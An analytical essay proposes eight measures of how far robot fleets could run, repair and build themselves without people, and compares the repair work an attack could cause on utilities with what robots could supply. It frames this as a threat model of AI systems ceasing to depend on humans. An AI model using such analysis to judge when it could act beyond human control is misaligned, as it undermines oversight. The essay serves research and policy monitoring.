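Several organisations grade robots on numbered scales, but the same number means something different on each. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025) ranks the skills that robots can perform commercially. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* compares robots with people, and BCG's *How physical AI is reshaping robotics today* concentrates on planning and reasoning. DCD's *Microsoft Research details early-stage modular robotics for data centers* describes Microsoft researchers' scale for repairs in data centres.

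| Scale | What Level 4 means |
|---|---|
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Delicate work that depends on force, such as driving a screw on the correct thread |
| OECD, manipulation | Handling varied objects in clutter, such as unloading a dishwasher |
| BCG | Turning a broad goal into a sequence of tasks |
| Microsoft, in DCD | Doing every repair in a data centre without human supervision |

China's five-level grading standard for humanoid robots has 22 main indicators and covers perception, decision-making, execution and collaboration, according to China Daily's *First humanoid robot intelligence grading standard released* (2025). Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* reports that the national standards system that followed in February 2026 also has five levels.

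The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026) proposes three levels of autonomy for use in American laws, based on how much of the planning the software does. A robot told to load a dishwasher is highly autonomous if it works out for itself which items to pick up and where to put them. This is clear enough for a law, but a robot could meet the definition and still need a person's help with half the plates.

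The OECD's five-level scales do require reliability. Its experts put the best robots of November 2024 at level 2 for both manipulation and general robotic intelligence. But the OECD found no benchmarks that fully cover the top two levels of manipulation, so progress at those levels would be hard to measure.

Only Microsoft's scale covers repair. A robot could move up the other scales while people spent just as many hours looking after it. For example, Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* (2026) sorts tasks into five stages, from early research to production, and its top stage includes Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that signals for human help when it can't handle an item.

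### Why shipments, funding and videos are weak signs

Shipment figures count sales, and most humanoids so far have gone to research, shows and similar uses. Shipments can even rise because robots break down. If a robot breaks after a year and its owner replaces it, the maker has shipped two robots to keep one at work.

Funding reflects what investors expect. The investment firm Activant Capital notes that Figure was valued at $39 billion when it had shipped about 150 robots. FANUC, with more than a million robots installed, was worth about $36 billion at the time.

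Videos of robots often leave out the most important details. In one that Epoch AI reviewed, a robot unlocked a door with a key, but it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had been trained on that same lock. In another, a robot from the University of California, Berkeley, positioned the planks of an IKEA shelf while a person put in all the screws.

Some robot makers now make similar criticisms. Peng Zhihui, AgiBot's chief technology officer, said in an announcement from AgiBot (2026) that the industry should stop judging robots by whether they can complete an impressive demonstration once. In October 2026 he proposed a measure called Worken, which AgiBot defines as:

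Worken = active robots × hours of autonomous work × output compared with a benchmark, such as a human worker's

Worken multiplies the number of robots by the hours each works by itself and by its output relative to a person's, so 100 robots working 16 hours at 40 per cent of a person's output score 640. This is much better than counting shipments, because it leaves out robots in storage and hours when a person is steering. But the score is the same whether five technicians look after the fleet or 50. *智元创新日发布Worken，具身智能开始从“能干活”走向“算产出* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Yesky, says Worken is still one company's proposal and needs more real data to support it.

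### Eight measurements

The measurements below run from the weakest evidence of independence to the strongest. A robot fleet can do useful work with many people helping, and it can run unattended for weeks but still need people for repairs. Robots that repair one another may still depend on people to make new ones.

| What it would show | Measurement | Unit | Who could collect it | Published today |
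|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful labour | Human support | Human hours per 1,000 robot hours | Owners, regulators | Rarely, and only in part |
| Useful labour | Set-up of a new task at a new site | Days, and engineer-hours | Customers, independent testers | A few company figures |
| Unattended operation | Median working time between interventions | Robot hours | Owners, regulators | No figures found for humanoids |
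| Unattended operation | Longest unattended run that includes an unplanned fault | Hours | Independent testers | None found |
| Unattended repair | Robot repairs done by robots | Per cent of repair hours | Owners, service firms | None found |
| Unattended repair | Field maintenance of power, water or communications equipment | Per cent of repair jobs | Utilities | None found |
| Self-expansion | Work in robot factories done by robots | Per cent of labour hours | Makers, auditors | None found |
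| Self-expansion | People needed to sustain a given AI population | Full-time workers | Statistical agencies, researchers | Only Cotra's guess |

### Useful labour

Human support should include every hour people spend watching, steering, resetting or repairing the robots, on site or remotely, and every hour they spend on standby. Robot hours should include only the time robots spend working.

Driverless taxis give a partial example. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. If every car drove around the clock, that would be 23 human hours per 1,000 vehicle hours. But the cars covered just over four million miles a week, or about 267,000 hours of driving at an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, which raises the figure to 44. Neither figure includes mechanics or cleaners. For conventional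 factory robots, Knuhtsen and colleagues report one person for every 12 to 20 robots, or 50 to 83 human hours per 1,000 robot hours.

This measure understates how much support slow robots need for the work they do. If one person supervises ten robots that each work at 40 per cent of human speed, the robots need 100 hours of supervision per 1,000 robot hours, but 250 hours to do what a person would do in 1,000. Dividing support hours by Worken, AgiBot's measure, would correct for speed, so Worken would be more informative if companies published support hours with it.

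A fleet can also become more dependent on people while the hours of human support per robot stay the same. If a fleet of 1,000 robots needs 200 human hours per robot each year, it needs about 100 full-time workers. If the fleet grows to 10,000 robots and each still needs 200 hours, it needs about 1,000 workers. Output grows tenfold with no loss of efficiency, but the fleet now relies on ten times as many people, who could stop it by walking out. To keep the number of workers at 100, support would have to fall to 20 hours per robot.

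The economy as a whole might still need fewer people. In the cost example for a $30,000 robot, each robot replaced about 1,750 hours of human work a year. At that rate, the 9,000 extra robots would replace nearly 8,000 workers and require only 900 more to support them. But if the support needed per robot stayed constant, people would always have to do about one hour of work for every nine that the robots took over, so the fleet would not become independent however large it grew.

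Set-up time starts when engineers first prepare for the job and ends when the robot completes a full shift at the agreed speed and success rate. Engineer-hours matter as well as days, since a company can finish in fewer days by sending more engineers. Makers could also shorten set-up time by choosing an easy site or repeating a familiar job. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that companies could install early AI-controlled picking arms within four weeks partly because they chose convenient spots and skipped difficult ones. An independent tester should therefore choose the task and the site, and not reveal them to the maker in advance.

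### Unattended operation

If the median working time between interventions is one hour, half of the periods between human interventions last longer than an hour. Remote help has to count as an intervention, but robot makers rarely disclose it.

Similar information has been hard to get from American driverless-vehicle companies. In February 2026, Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies, among other things, how many remote assistance sessions they had per vehicle-mile or per trip, and how many of those sessions changed the vehicle's driving. He noted that companies had said little about how often people stepped in, except where a few state laws required it. In March, Senator Markey's office (2026) reported "a stunning lack of transparency". The same questions would work for humanoids, with robot hours in place of miles, but regulators would probably have to require companies to answer.

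A median can also overstate a robot's reliability. If the five gaps between interventions are 0.1, 0.1, 10, 10 and 10 hours, the median is 10 hours, although the robot needed help about once every six hours. Owners should also publish the total number of interventions.

A high success rate may not show how often robots need a person's help. AgiBot (2026) reported that its robots completed 64,828 tasks at Longcheer's tablet factory with a success rate of 99.99 per cent, which means six or seven failures, but tasks that needed help may have counted as successes. The working time is also uncertain. AgiBot reported "more than 64 hours of operation", while the Shanghai government's account gave 144 hours. By AgiBot's figure, the eight robots may have worked only about 512 robot-hours in total.

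The longest unattended run should count only if it includes an unplanned failure and the machines recover and resume production without human help, whether on site or remote. Ordinary lights-out runs don't test this because, as Knuhtsen and colleagues note, the plants schedule downtime in advance for a person to make repairs.

Record runs can also be luck. Suppose a plant has 50 machine cells, and each stops at random about every 300 hours with a fault that only a person can clear. About one cell in 11 would still run for a month (720 hours) without stopping. If all 50 started together, at least one would almost certainly last that long. A better test would be for an outsider to unplug a cable or jam a conveyor at a time the operators don't know.

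### Unattended repair

A repair should count as done by robots only if they find the fault, replace or mend the part and test the result. The measure should be robots' share of repair hours, because counting jobs gives too much weight to easy ones. If robots do 90 battery changes that take three minutes each, and people replace ten gearboxes that take four hours each, robots do 90 per cent of the jobs but only about 10 per cent of the hours. Owners could also avoid repairs by scrapping broken robots, which would move the human labour from repair workshops to the factories that make replacements.

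China may soon be able to collect some of the data. The Beijing municipal government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a system that gives each humanoid a 29-character identity number and covers maintenance, decommissioning and recycling. If the system recorded whether a person or a robot did each repair and how long it took, officials could calculate the share of repair work done by robots. The system could also show how long humanoids last.

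Data centres are a likely place for early progress because their equipment is standardised and AI systems depend on it. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) defines a self-maintaining system as one where software controls robots that do maintenance and repairs. Its abstract describes an entire data centre of this kind as "many years away". DCD later reported that the Microsoft team was exploring robots between Levels 2 and 3 of its scale, where Level 3 robots complete whole repairs with limited human supervision.

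Even if robots did every repair, a single fault might disable all of them. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* considers this problem for data centres in space. In the 2026 design, mobile robots bring parts to fixed arms and the arms can repair the mobile robots, with people stepping in only as a last resort. If each of four robots works 95 per cent of the time and any two are enough, the chance that enough are working is

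1 − 0.05⁴ − 4 × 0.95 × 0.05³ = 0.9995

The paper calls this optimistic because robots that share software, tools or power can fail together. If a shared fault stopped all four 1 per cent of the time, the system would be short of robots about 20 times as often. An owner who reports that robots do all the repairs should therefore also report what happens when the repair robots stop.

Field maintenance is a harder test, because the robot has to travel to equipment that its makers didn't choose and deal with whatever has broken. A job should count only if the robot repairs or replaces something and the equipment goes back into service, with nobody on site or controlling the robot remotely. Utilities could calculate the share of jobs that meet this standard from the repair records they already keep. They would have to leave out inspections, which robots already do commercially in remote places,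 and routine jobs such as cleaning solar panels. Otherwise the share could rise quickly while human crews still replaced every failed transformer.

### Self-expansion

The share of factory work done by robots is the hours of human work they replace, divided by those hours plus the hours people still work. It should include work on the motors, gears and electronics as well as final assembly. Suppose robots replace 20 hours of human work on each new robot and people still do another 20, including 15 making joints. If the company starts buying the joints from a supplier, the robots' share in its own factory rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although people do as much work in total as before.

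It is also hard to decide how many human hours a fixed machine replaces. A screw-driving station may do in seconds what would take a person several minutes. Counting the total human hours that go into each finished robot, including hours worked at suppliers, would avoid this problem. If that total fell towards zero, robots would be close to making more of themselves, provided robots could also build and equip the factories.

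Cotra's count of the people needed to sustain an AI population would come closest to measuring self-sufficiency directly, because it covers mines, chip factories and power stations as well as robots. In the conversation she asked how many humans could drop dead today without affecting the AI systems. The answer depends on how long the systems have to keep running. Existing chips might run for years without chip engineers, but losing the crews who keep the electricity on could matter within days. A useful count would therefore give separate numbers for a month, a year and ten years, because a low number for a month would mostly reflect the size of the stockpiles.

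### Measuring both sides of the gap

All eight measurements concern construction, but the gap also depends on disruption. Tests such as AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system show whether a model can break into the system, but not how much physical repair an attack would require.

One way to compare AI systems' ability to disrupt with their ability to maintain is to measure both in hours of repair work. Utilities could use recovery exercises and records of past failures to estimate how many hours of on-site work the worst plausible remote attack would cause. They could then estimate how many of those hours robots could supply in a month without human help. The figures here are invented for a single utility.

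| Situation | Repair work an attack could cause | Repair work robots could do | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 19,000 hours |
| Robots can do ten times as much | 20,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours |
| The utility protects its equipment better | 5,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 4,000 hours |
| The utility connects more equipment, and robots can do twice as much | 40,000 hours | 2,000 hours | 38,000 hours |

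Better protection narrows the gap most in this example, even though the robots haven't improved. The utility might have added barriers between its office computers and its substations, or kept hand-operated switches like those in Ukraine. An attack would then do less damage, but AI systems would depend on human repair crews as much as before. If robots could do ten times as much, the gap would also narrow, but the possible damage would stay the same and AI systems would depend less on people. The size of the gap alone doesn't show which change occurred, so anyone tracking it needs to measure both the possible damage and how much robots can do.

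In the last row, the gap doubles even though robots improve, because the utility has connected more equipment that an attacker could damage. A count of robot repairs alone would show the improvement but not the wider gap.

Utilities have good reason to keep the disruption figure secret, since attackers could use a detailed version to choose targets. A regulator could publish a national total instead. The figure for robots should include only those that would still work after the attack.
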